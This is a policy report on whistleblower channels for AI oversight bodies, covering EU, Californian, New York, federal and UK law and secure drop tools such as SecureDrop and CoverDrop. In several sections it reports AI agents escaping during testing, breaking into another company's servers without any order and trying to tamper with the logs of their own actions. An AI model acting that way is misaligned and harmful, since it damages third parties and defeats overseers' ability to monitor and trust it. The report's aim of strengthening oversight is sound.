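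The Office has so far moved slowly compared with the incidents. Bloomberg dates the requests to October, though they may overlap with the ones from August. Even if the Office sent them as late as 14 October, when Euronews published its report, 51 days had passed by the time Bloomberg wrote that the Commission was still studying the replies. OpenAI's agents took less time than that to get from their first internet access to Hugging Face's servers.

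### Does the Act cover testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' models were in testing when they escaped. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks nobody who drafted it foresaw agents escaping during a test, and that it is hard to argue a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

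An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources described another possible argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

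Scannell's reading seems more natural for a model that never leaves the company's computers, since the exemption explicitly mentions testing. It is less convincing once an agent has broken into someone else's servers, because the servers' owner was not taking part in a test. The courts may eventually have to decide.

The two arguments for enforcement differ on when the Office could act on a tip. If the Commission can act only after an escape has affected the EU market, the Office would not yet have authority to use a tip about a skipped test or an unwatched training run, the kind of tip that could prevent an accident. If a developer can break the Act by failing to assess a risk during research, the Office could act on the same tip at once.

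### What the Office could do with the skipped-test tip

The engineer's company has not released its new model, so it would probably invoke the exemption. The Office could reply that research teams have been using the model for three weeks to write and run code, and that this ordinary work no longer counts as testing. It is hard to say which side would win.

The Office might have a stronger basis for asking about the models that the company already sells in Europe. Many developers write a Safety and Security Framework under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. If the company's framework includes the promised test, an official could ask for evidence that the company follows the framework.

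The official can also use the framework to work out whom to ask. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in its framework. The official could request records from both the team that owns the risk and the team that provides assurance. If only one has a record of the test, it is worth asking why.

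To protect the engineer, the Office could put a broad question to several developers at once, as it did with its first requests in August. It might ask when staff began using each internal model and when the companies ran each safety test.

If the engineer's company answered that it ran the test after the model's first use, the Office would have confirmed her central claim without learning who she is. The company might instead reply that it had run the test under another name. An official could then ask the engineer through the mailbox whether that test measures the same ability, without repeating anything the company had supplied in confidence.

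Experts with access to the model could evaluate whether it can evade human monitoring, and so whether skipping the test mattered, but they could not tell from its behaviour whether anybody had tested it three weeks earlier.

The Office would find some facts hard to establish without an insider. Test records may not show why nobody ran the test, whether a senior manager approved the decision or whether someone wrote the log afterwards. These facts could affect the size of a fine, but the Office doesn't need them to find out whether the company ran the test on time.

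To impose a fine, the Office would have to show that the company had breached a duty under the Act. Proof that the test was missing, or that the company had broken a public promise, would not be enough, and the company would argue that the exemption covered it. The Office could get a quicker result by asking the company to run the test now and limit the model's use until it has the results. The company might agree without conceding the legal point, because a late test costs far less than a dispute with the Commission.

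If the Office decided it had no authority over the unreleased model, it could keep the tip on file. Once the company put the model on the EU market and submitted its detailed report, an official could compare the test dates in the report with the week the engineer had named.

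## American and British law: who is protected and who can receive a tip

An employee of an AI company in San Francisco can write to the European AI Office, but the Office cannot stop her employer from dismissing her. She needs American law for that, and it mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. Many of the risks that worry AI staff involve no lawbreaking. California tried to narrow this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Congress is considering a broader law, and Britain relies on a general whistleblower law from the 1990s.

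### What SB 53 lets employees report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

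SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition probably includes most staff whose work relates to safety, but a court might limit it to the few who handle catastrophic risks.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

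- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This is a high threshold. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face that no human had ordered, but nobody is known to have died and no reported damage came near $1 billion. An employee who foresaw a break-in of that size would have had to argue that it could easily be much worse.

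Employees can avoid the threshold by reporting a violation of SB 53 itself. An older state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to a government agency, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees who are not "covered".

This is the better route for the engineer in the skipped-test case. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A promise to test new models for their ability to evade human monitoring would fit there. If the company made that promise in its framework, skipping the test broke the law, and the engineer doesn't have to estimate how many people might die.

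A promise made only in a blog post is harder to enforce. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that sincerely promised to run the test and later skipped it might not have made a false statement.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

Under SB 53, a large developer must give covered employees a way to report concerns to the company anonymously. It must update the sender every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The law does not specify how a company should update someone it cannot identify, but the company would presumably need a two-way mailbox.

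The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies could probably work out who sent a report, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. It also notes that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still lose her job.

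An oversight body doesn't see these reports when they arrive, but it could use them later. If the engineer's company received a report about the skipped test in March, its directors should have seen it by the end of June and could not credibly claim ignorance in September. An investigator could ask for the report and every monthly update. But the company learns of the complaint first and could alter its records. SB 53 does not require employees to report internally before they contact the state.

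### What reaches the state

Employees can report to California's Attorney General through a telephone hotline that existed before SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the state's channels for having no confidentiality requirement, and Luskin (2025) makes a similar criticism in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. SB 53 has no such requirement, but the older hotline law requires officials to keep the names of the caller and the employer confidential during their initial review (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 11 September 2025).

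The protection is weaker once the Attorney General has an employee's report. The Attorney General may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Officials must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include the employee's confidentiality. An anonymous source does not have to rely on officials to protect her name, though they could still pass on details that identify her.

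The Governor's Office of Emergency Services runs a separate system for "critical safety incidents". Its California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report them confidentially. Reports must include the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to review those from the public.

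Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions, which might qualify. A test that the company skipped would not qualify, because no model deceived anyone. But the office receives quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, so it could check whether the company's latest summary mentions the test.

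The public will learn little from individual reports. According to CalMatters (2025), people cannot obtain incident reports through public records requests, and even the versions sent to legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised, combined information each year about the covered employees' reports the office has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for incidents. These could be the first official figures on how often American AI staff report dangers to a government. But the Attorney General does not have to state how many reports investigators confirmed, so there may be no substantiation rate. It is also unclear how the office would count anonymous reports, because it cannot tell whether the sender is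 a covered employee.

### Did late amendments weaken the law?

The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators rewrote dozens of lines of SB 53 between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before it passed. The Assembly committee's analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), is dated 16 July, so it describes the bill before those changes.

| | July 2025 version | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger | All employees of large developers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
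| Outside firms that assess or manage catastrophic risk | Protected, with their staff | Not protected |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | An incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any that a model conducts or assists | Those without meaningful human oversight |

The critics are right that fewer people can now safely report a danger that breaks no law. The loss of outside evaluators such as Irregular may matter most to an oversight body, because their records could corroborate a tip independently of the developer.

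Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. The San Francisco Public Press overstated the law's limits when it reported that harm must usually have happened before an employee can claim protection. It relied on the definition of a critical safety incident, which SB 53 uses to decide which employees are covered. Some changes also widened the law. Legislators halved the casualty threshold, and the ban on retaliation now applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

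The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the newspaper that he could not recall why legislators had made the late changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the groups that sponsored the bill, said that AI companies worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the law unfairly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise attributes the narrowing to opponents' concerns. Even after the changes, three business groups argued that existing law was sufficient and that terms such as "specific and substantial danger" were too subjective.

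The argument about secrecy is fairly weak, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and colleagues but does not explicitly protect publication. There is little evidence on whether wider protection would have produced many more unfair reports. In studies of the False Claims Act, stronger rewards led to more suits without making them less credible, but a reward is a different incentive from protection.

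### New York

New York's RAISE Act leaves employees to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That law, section 740 of the Labor Law, protects people who report a violation of law or what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no casualty threshold, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that serious harm to one person can be enough. Unlike California's law, it covers independent contractors.

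An employee in New York must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor before she contacts a public body. The law makes exceptions, for example if the danger is imminent and serious or if she reasonably believes that a warning would lead the company to destroy evidence. An anonymous source who follows the normal rule becomes an obvious suspect as soon as a regulator contacts her employer.

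### The federal proposals

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the committee responsible for labour. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that back the bill.

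The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry. They could report any violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. A reasonable belief would be enough for any of these reports, even if it proved wrong.

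Recipients of protected reports include regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, members of Congress and people inside the company with authority to act. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", which may not include members of Congress.

A worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department under the procedure that aviation workers use, and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Her employer could not force her into private arbitration. SB 53 does not list back pay or compensation, though the Institute for Law & AI expects that an employee could win damages.

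In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same text to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covered them.

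The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues, who support stronger protection, write that all three proposals generally use a reasonable-belief standard, cover both internal and external reports, and restrict forced arbitration. They consider Grassley's bill the strongest and praise the Great American AI Act only "to an extent".

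None of these three proposals had become law by 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen them. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only one bill as enacted by 3 August, and it concerned non-consensual sexual images.

### Britain's list of approved recipients

Britain protects whistleblowers through the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998. The Act covers workers, including agency staff and many contractors, who reasonably believe that a report is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a breach of a legal obligation and a likely danger to any individual's health or safety. The Act has no equivalent of California's threshold of 50 casualties, though a tribunal may take "likely" to mean more than possible. A confidentiality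 agreement cannot prevent a report that the Act protects.

The conditions for protection depend on who receives the report. They are fairly easy to meet if an employee tells her employer or a lawyer. She can also tell a "prescribed person", an outside body that ministers have approved for particular subjects, if she reasonably believes that the subject is within its remit and that her information is substantially true. If she tells anyone else, she usually has to meet further tests. For instance, she might have to show that she expected her employer to punish her for raising the matter internally, and that telling that recipient was reasonable in the circumstances.

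The AI Security Institute was not a prescribed person in 2025, although ministers can add a body to the list without a new Act of Parliament. An engineer in London who wrote to the institute might still win her case, since a government body that specialises in AI safety is a sensible place to send a warning. But she would be much less sure of winning in advance than if she had written to a prescribed person.

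She could instead write to the Health and Safety Executive, which is a prescribed person for dangers that work activities pose to workers and the public, though its inspectors know far more about factories than about language models. Members of Parliament are also on the list of prescribed persons, but an individual MP cannot demand a test log. Adding the AI Security Institute to the list would solve the legal problem for reports on the matters it covers, and would normally require the institute to publish yearly figures on the reports it received.

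### Two institutes that have to ask politely

The institute's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither body is known to run a dedicated channel for insiders, though anyone can write to either one.

SB 53 would probably protect a covered employee in California who wrote to CAISI, because CAISI is plausibly a "federal authority" under that law. Grassley's bill might not protect her, since CAISI neither regulates companies nor enforces the law. Congress could fix this by naming CAISI as a recipient. SB 53 does not list foreign bodies such as the British institute.

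Another federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, affects what she can safely attach. It gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not mention foreign officials, so sending the same internal document to officials in London or Brussels would be riskier than sending it to officials in Sacramento. It also does not protect someone who reports a model they think is dangerous but lawful.

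Neither institute can compel a developer to answer questions, but each could use a tip to decide what to test. If the engineer wrote that nobody had tested a new model's ability to evade monitoring, the institute could offer to run that test. The offer might also protect her, because the institutes routinely ask developers for access and one more request would not necessarily suggest that an insider had written to them. The company could refuse, but that would prove little because it might have other reasons to keep an unreleased model private. The institute could then pass the tip to a body with stronger powers, if there is one and the source agrees.

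### Where the skipped-test tip would stall

| Where the engineer works | What protects her | Where the tip could stall |
|---|---|---|
| California | The Labor Code, if she reasonably believes the company broke its framework | The promise is not in the framework, or officials lack the expertise to investigate |
| New York | The state's general law, usually after she warns a supervisor | She has to alert the company first |
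| Elsewhere in the US, if Congress passes Grassley's bill | The bill, if she reasonably believes the company ignored a specific danger | No federal agency has clear authority over the danger |
| Britain | The 1996 Act, with less certainty if she writes to the AI Security Institute | The institute cannot demand the test log |

California is the most promising of these because the Attorney General could have both a law to enforce and the means to investigate. SB 53 gives the Attorney General's office no new power to demand records, but the office already has general investigative subpoena powers. It could ask the company to show when it ran each test that its framework requires. The company might reply that its framework promises the test only before "extensive" internal use, and that use by a few research teams does not count. If the Attorney General won, the maximum penalty would be $1 million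 per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as large. The public would benefit mainly because the company would have to run the test.

Skipping a test breaks no federal law by itself, so under the federal bill the engineer would need some reason to think that this model posed a specific danger. She might not have one, since the skipped test was supposed to provide the evidence.

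### Why anonymous sources need protection

A source who withholds her name may still be identified, especially if only a few people could have sent the tip. Her legal protection then depends on whether she chose the right recipient and had reasonable grounds when she sent it.

Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove. In California, the engineer would first have to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. But it could dispute the first point by saying it never knew who sent the tip.

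The company might mistakenly punish one of the engineer's five colleagues, who has made no report that would earn him protection. California's general law covers him, because it forbids employers to retaliate against someone they believe has reported lawbreaking. SB 53's own section and Grassley's bill refer only to people who have made a report. Legislators who want anonymous tips should probably protect everyone in the anonymity set, since an employee may hesitate to write if a colleague could lose his job for it.

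Protection can also make a tip more useful. An employee who expects to keep her job, or to win it back, can risk naming the model and the week, answering questions and eventually testifying, while one without protection has good reason to send only a vague warning. But California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten minutes. For now, the engineer's own lawsuit is a more serious deterrent, but to bring it she would have to reveal that she sent the tip.

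## Secure drop systems: how a source stays hidden

The engineer needs a court only if her employer discovers or guesses that she sent the tip. A secure drop system makes that less likely. It is a website or app that lets her send files and messages without revealing her name or her computer's address, and lets the recipient write back. The best-known one, SecureDrop, was built for journalists, but an oversight body could run it too. *SecureDrop for Sources*, a guide from Freedom of the Press Foundation, the US nonprofit that maintains the software, reports that dozens of news organisations use it.

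### A document's route through SecureDrop

Suppose an oversight body has installed SecureDrop, and the engineer has a PDF of the new model's launch checklist, on which the line for the promised test is blank.

The source connects through Tor, a network that passes her traffic through several volunteers' computers so that no single volunteer can tell both who she is and which site she is visiting. This hides her internet address from the oversight body and the site from her internet provider. The provider can still see that she is using Tor and may keep a record of it, so Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Before you submit* advises sources to avoid their home and workplace networks and to work from a busy café they don't normally visit.

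SecureDrop gives a source a codename of seven random words on her first visit. The codename replaces an email address and password, so she doesn't have to give the oversight body anything that leads back to her. The server stores only a scrambled version of the codename, which someone who stole the database could not use to log in as her. But if her employer finds a written copy of the codename, the employer can read any replies she has not deleted and send messages as her. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *How To Submit* tells sources to memorise the codename and then destroy any written copy.

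When she uploads the checklist, the server encrypts it with a key that can lock files but not unlock them. The recipient keeps the unlocking key, so a thief who took the server's disks could not read the file. The server is also on the recipient's premises, so a court or police force that wants its contents has to ask the recipient, who can object, and cannot quietly get them from a hosting company.

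The file reaches the server in readable form before the server encrypts it, so an intruder who already controlled the server could read everything that arrived, as well as the replies. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that encrypts messages all the way from the source to the recipient. The foundation planned to start building it into SecureDrop in 2026.

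An official then downloads the checklist to a special laptop, which opens it in a temporary environment with no internet access. This protects the official's other files if the PDF contains malware. It also protects the engineer, because a file designed to secretly alert its owner when opened cannot send the alert. Older installations use a separate computer that never goes online, and staff carry the files to it by hand.

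If the official asks whether the checklist is the final version, the question waits on the server until the engineer logs in again with her codename. SecureDrop cannot alert her because it has no address for her. The official should ask the most important questions in the first reply, in case she returns only once.

### What the auditors found

Femmer and Sesterhenn (2026), in *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application*, examined the recipient's side of the system. They found four vulnerabilities, none of which they rated high or critical. An attacker who had taken over one component of the recipient's laptop could use the worst of these to read the recipient's replies and impersonate the source. The auditors thought such a takeover would be very difficult. The developers had not fixed the flaw by April 2026 but said they would.

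The audit did not cover the server, where the auditors thought a break-in would do the most damage. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Help SecureDrop test WEBCAT Alpha* mentions an earlier audit of SecureDrop by another firm, 7ASecurity, which found one medium- and two low-severity flaws. The developers fixed all three.

Two of the auditors' remarks about the design may matter more to an oversight body than the bugs. Every authorised reader can see every source's messages, so one careless or dishonest official could expose them all. An administrator could also install software that leaks sources' identities, and colleagues would probably not notice. The auditors recommend requiring two people for sensitive changes.

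Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Threat Model* assumes that the host organisation will resist every request to identify a source or hand over submissions. A newspaper can promise to do that, but a regulator may have a legal duty to share its files with prosecutors, courts or legislators, so it can best protect a source by not collecting identifying details.

### GlobaLeaks and Italy's anti-corruption authority

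GlobaLeaks, another free system, asks the source to fill in a questionnaire, much like the forms that regulators already use. She can connect through Tor or with an ordinary browser, which is easier but might let other parties log her internet address. GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* calls a source who uses an ordinary browser "confidential" even if she never gives her name. In this report's terms, she would still be anonymous to the recipient, though easier to trace. The recipient can require Tor, but may lose sources who find it difficult or alarming.

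By default, GlobaLeaks also leaves in place a file's metadata, which is information such as its author and the time and device of its creation. The metadata in the engineer's PDF might help show that the checklist dates from the week of the launch, but it might also contain the name of the account that made the copy. GlobaLeaks treats metadata as part of the evidence and advises recipients to remove it before showing the file to anyone else, preferably by handing over a printed copy.

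The default setting deletes reports after 90 days. This limits what a thief could steal, but 90 days is too short for many regulators. An AI oversight body would have to keep some tips longer, for instance while it waited for a company to release the model in question.

Italy's anti-corruption authority, ANAC, launched a national reporting platform based on GlobaLeaks in 2018. According to ANAC's *Undicesima Giornata dei Responsabili Anticorruzione*, the authority opened 1,931 files on whistleblowers' reports in 2025. All but 111 arrived through the online platform, which shows that a public authority can receive nearly all its reports this way. ANAC could not proceed with 460 (24%) because they did not meet the necessary conditions. That figure does not measure how many reports were false, and the totals do not show how many senders were anonymous.

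When another organisation forwards a report to ANAC, the platform issues a temporary code that the person who wrote it can use to reach her report there, according to ANAC's user manual. If an AI safety institute passed a tip to a regulator, a similar code would let the engineer keep talking to the regulator without either body knowing who she is.

Outside experts have tested GlobaLeaks too. Radically Open Security (2019) spent a month looking for weaknesses, though the software has changed a lot since then. GlobaLeaks' *Security Audits* says the project tries to arrange an independent audit at least every two years and lists the published reports.

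### CoverDrop: hiding that anyone sent a message

Using Tor can itself attract suspicion. In Session's *Interview with CoverDrop author Dan*, one of CoverDrop's designers points out that if a company has a leak and only one employee uses Tor, that person is in trouble even if nobody can tell whom they contacted.

CoverDrop avoids this by hiding messages in the traffic of a popular app. Researchers at the University of Cambridge designed it, and The Guardian added it to its news app in 2025. As Hackaday's *Secure communication buried in a news app* (2026) explains, every copy of the app regularly sends a small block of encrypted data to the newspaper's system, and nearly all of these blocks are meaningless. When a source writes to a journalist, the app sends her encrypted message in place of a meaningless block. All the blocks are the same size, so someone watching the network cannot tell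 her from any other reader. The app also encrypts what it stores, to make it hard for anyone who seizes her phone to tell whether she has used the feature.

*CoverDrop* (2022), which introduced the system, drew on workshops with journalists and concluded that sources had no secure way to make first contact. They tended to start with an insecure channel and move to a system like SecureDrop later, when it might be too late. CoverDrop is for that first contact. Its data blocks have to be small because millions of ordinary readers pay for the data, and according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *CoverDrop*, a source who wants to send large documents must use another system or meet the journalist.

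To get the same benefit, an oversight body would have to add the feature to an app that many people already use, such as a government services app. Few people would install a separate app released by the body, and having it on a phone would look suspicious.

Even with CoverDrop, the engineer would be hidden only among the few people who knew about the skipped test, but the company would have one less clue that might tell them apart.

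### What software cannot hide

By the time the engineer's file reaches any of these systems, her company may already have recorded what she did. Her work laptop may log the websites she visits and the files she copies, which is why the Freedom of the Press Foundation tells sources never to use an employer's device. She could photograph the screen with her own phone instead, but the foundation's *Working with Submissions* warns that digital photographs carry metadata, sometimes including the location, and that many phones automatically copy pictures to a cloud service.

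The company's document system may also list everyone who opened, searched for or printed the checklist. Downloading it could expose the engineer if she has never opened it before, though one more visit reveals nothing if she opens it every day for work. An oversight body that can demand records often needs only the checklist's name and location, not her copy.

A company can also give each reader a slightly different copy. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, lists watermarks, altered wording or fonts, unusual spacing and the tiny dots that some printers add to a page as possible differences. If a document has ten places where either of two phrases would work, the company can produce 2^10, or 1,024, versions. Anyone who quotes enough of those passages back to the company reveals whose copy they have.

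Deleting the metadata does not remove these marks, because they are in the text or on the page. Printing and scanning the document may not remove them either. OpenNews' *Scrubbing Metadata from Files* warns that a recipient may have to reconstruct a marked document before publishing it, since even a redacted original could be too risky. An official can usually avoid the problem by not showing or quoting the document.

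The engineer's writing style could also identify her. A manager who has read her reports for years might recognise a favourite phrase or a habit of punctuation, so the official should paraphrase her messages as well. The engineer could use a language model to disguise her style, but not one that her employer runs, because the company might keep a copy of the draft.

### The Reality Winner case

In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at a US government facility in Georgia, printed a top-secret intelligence report and posted it to a news outlet, The Intercept. Garrick (2017), in *Criminal Complaint*, gives the FBI's sworn account of how investigators found her:

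1. On 30 May the outlet contacted the agency that had written the report. It said it was preparing a story and gave the agency a copy of the document.
2. The agency confirmed that the report was genuine. It noticed what looked like folds or creases in the pages, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building.
3. The agency's records showed that six people had printed it.
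4. The agency checked those six people's work computers. Only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet.
5. On 3 June, four days after the outlet's first contact, Winner told the FBI that she had printed and posted the report.

The emails had nothing to do with the leak. Raw Story's *'Intercept’ leaker arrest resulted from a search warrant for podcast transcripts* quotes another court document, which describes one email as a request for podcast transcripts and a second as confirmation of a subscription. Many people must have written to the outlet about its podcasts, but only one of them had also printed the report.

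The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) said that the outlet did not know who had sent it the document, and stressed that the FBI's allegations were unproven. Winner pleaded guilty in 2018, so there is now no serious doubt that she was the source.

The outlet probably made the investigation quicker and easier, but investigators might well have found Winner without its help. By sharing the copy, the outlet told the agency which report had leaked and gave it a reason to check who had printed it. But the published story would have identified the report anyway, and Winner had left other traces. According to the search-warrant affidavit, as quoted in emptywheel's *Maddow’s Forgery and Mistaken Timing*, she had searched the classified system for terms that led her to the report, and it was the only intelligence report she printed that month. Popular accounts often blame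 printer dots, but the FBI's complaint does not mention them.

The Intercept understandably showed the document to the agency to check whether it was genuine. A regulator could avoid the risk of exposing the source by asking the company for the launch checklists of several models and comparing the company's version with the engineer's.

### Intermediaries for AI staff

The engineer may not want to start with a regulator if she is unsure whether the missing test matters, or wants a lawyer's advice before she sends anything. At least two nonprofits offer this kind of help to AI staff.

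AIWI, which advised the European AI Office on its inbox, runs Third Opinion, a service for people who are unsure about a concern. They send a question, without any confidential information, through an encrypted tool available over Tor. AIWI puts the question to independent experts and passes on their answers. If the sender is still worried, AIWI helps them find a lawyer. It promises never to act on a question without the sender's consent, and deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

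A service like this might have helped the OpenAI staff who, by the company's account, did not understand the warning signs they saw in May 2026. It could also spare regulators some mistaken tips, and *Launching Third Opinion* gives avoiding false alarms as one of its aims. But in such a small industry, an expert may be able to guess which company a question is about. The deletion rule protects a source from hackers and court orders, but it could leave her without a record if she later has to prove that she raised a concern. She would need to keep her own record somewhere her employer could not find it.

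The nonprofit Psst launched an encrypted online "safe" in January 2025, TIME reports, where technology and government insiders can leave information about possible wrongdoing. They can speak to a free lawyer immediately, anonymously if they like, or ask Psst to do nothing unless someone else reports a similar concern. People whom Psst has connected can then go as a group to a journalist, a member of Congress or a regulator, according to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025). Psst says it encrypts both the information and the source's contact details. A source who gives those details is confidential rather than anonymous to Psst, but she may remain anonymous to a regulator that later receives her information.

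Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, and 55 employees used a test version of the safe, its co-founder told GIJN. One client was Attaullah Baig, the former head of security for WhatsApp, who later sued Meta publicly. These figures suggest that technology workers want such a service, but they do not show how many of the concerns were accurate or whether any regulator acted on them.

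The legal protection is also uncertain. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Psst.org* says that legal privilege covers what people put in the safe. Privilege generally keeps conversations between lawyers and their clients out of court, but it is harder to predict how a judge would treat a deposit from someone who had asked Psst's lawyers not to act yet, or an internal document that existed before the source contacted them. An employer with a lot of money at stake would have good reason to challenge the privilege in court.

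Both organisations could improve the tips that reach an oversight body by helping people decide what to say and what to leave out. But they also add another group of people, and another computer system, that could expose the source.

### What an oversight body has to add

The hardware and staff for a secure drop system cost more than the software. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Welcome to SecureDrop’s documentation!* puts the hardware at $2,200 to $2,400. The oversight body also needs an administrator who knows Linux and a second person to approve sensitive changes. Someone has to check the inbox every working day, and more often if the body invites emergency reports. Since anyone on the internet can upload forged documents, malware or thousands of large files, staff need to practise handling hostile submissions. They must not follow a link or scan a QR code from a submission on an ordinary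 computer or phone, because that could alert whoever controls the link.

The oversight body needs rules on who sees the original tip. Two intake officers might open it, store an untouched version as evidence and write a summary without the details that could identify the source. Investigators would work from the summary, and anyone who wanted the original would have to give a reason and sign for it. SecureDrop does not enforce this division, so the body would have to give SecureDrop accounts only to the intake officers. A summary can lose a technical detail that an investigator would have recognised as important, so the intake officers should be specialists and should relay investigators' questions to the source.

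The rules must also cover what the oversight body shares with outsiders. Officials should never send the company a copy of a leaked document or quote from it. If a court or another agency demands the document, a lawyer should check whether a summary would be enough.

Finally, the body needs a plan for material it should not hold. The most dangerous example is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A well-meaning source might send them as proof that the model is dangerous, which would make the body an attractive target for criminals and foreign governments.

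A source is unlikely to send a model's weights through SecureDrop by accident, because each upload is limited to 500 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a source would have to split it into 4,000 uploads. But a password or a link to the weights would fit in a single line of text, and a few pages could reveal a valuable training method.

The best time to prevent this is before the source uploads anything. The submission page could tell her not to send weights, passwords or customers' data, but to describe the material and say where the company keeps it. If such material arrives anyway, staff should make no further copies, use no passwords or links from it, and restrict access to two named people while a lawyer decides whether to seal or destroy it.

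The hardest decision is whether to tell the company that a source has taken its weights. The company needs to know, because the source's own computer may not be secure, but a warning would start a search for her. The body should publish its policy on the submission page, so that she knows the consequences before she sends the file.

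## Verifying a leaked document or an unnamed source

Suppose an oversight body receives the engineer's launch checklist, with its blank line for the promised test, through a secure drop system. Officials need to know whether the document is authentic, meaning that it came from the company unaltered, whether the sender was in a position to know what happened, and whether the company really skipped the test.

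These questions can have different answers. The checklist could be genuine but misleading, because it was an early draft or because staff ran the test and forgot to fill in the line. An employee might type up a fake checklist because she was afraid to copy the real one, and still be right about the test. A well-placed source can also lie. The Iraqi informant code-named Curveball had trained as a chemical engineer, but he invented the weapons laboratories he described.

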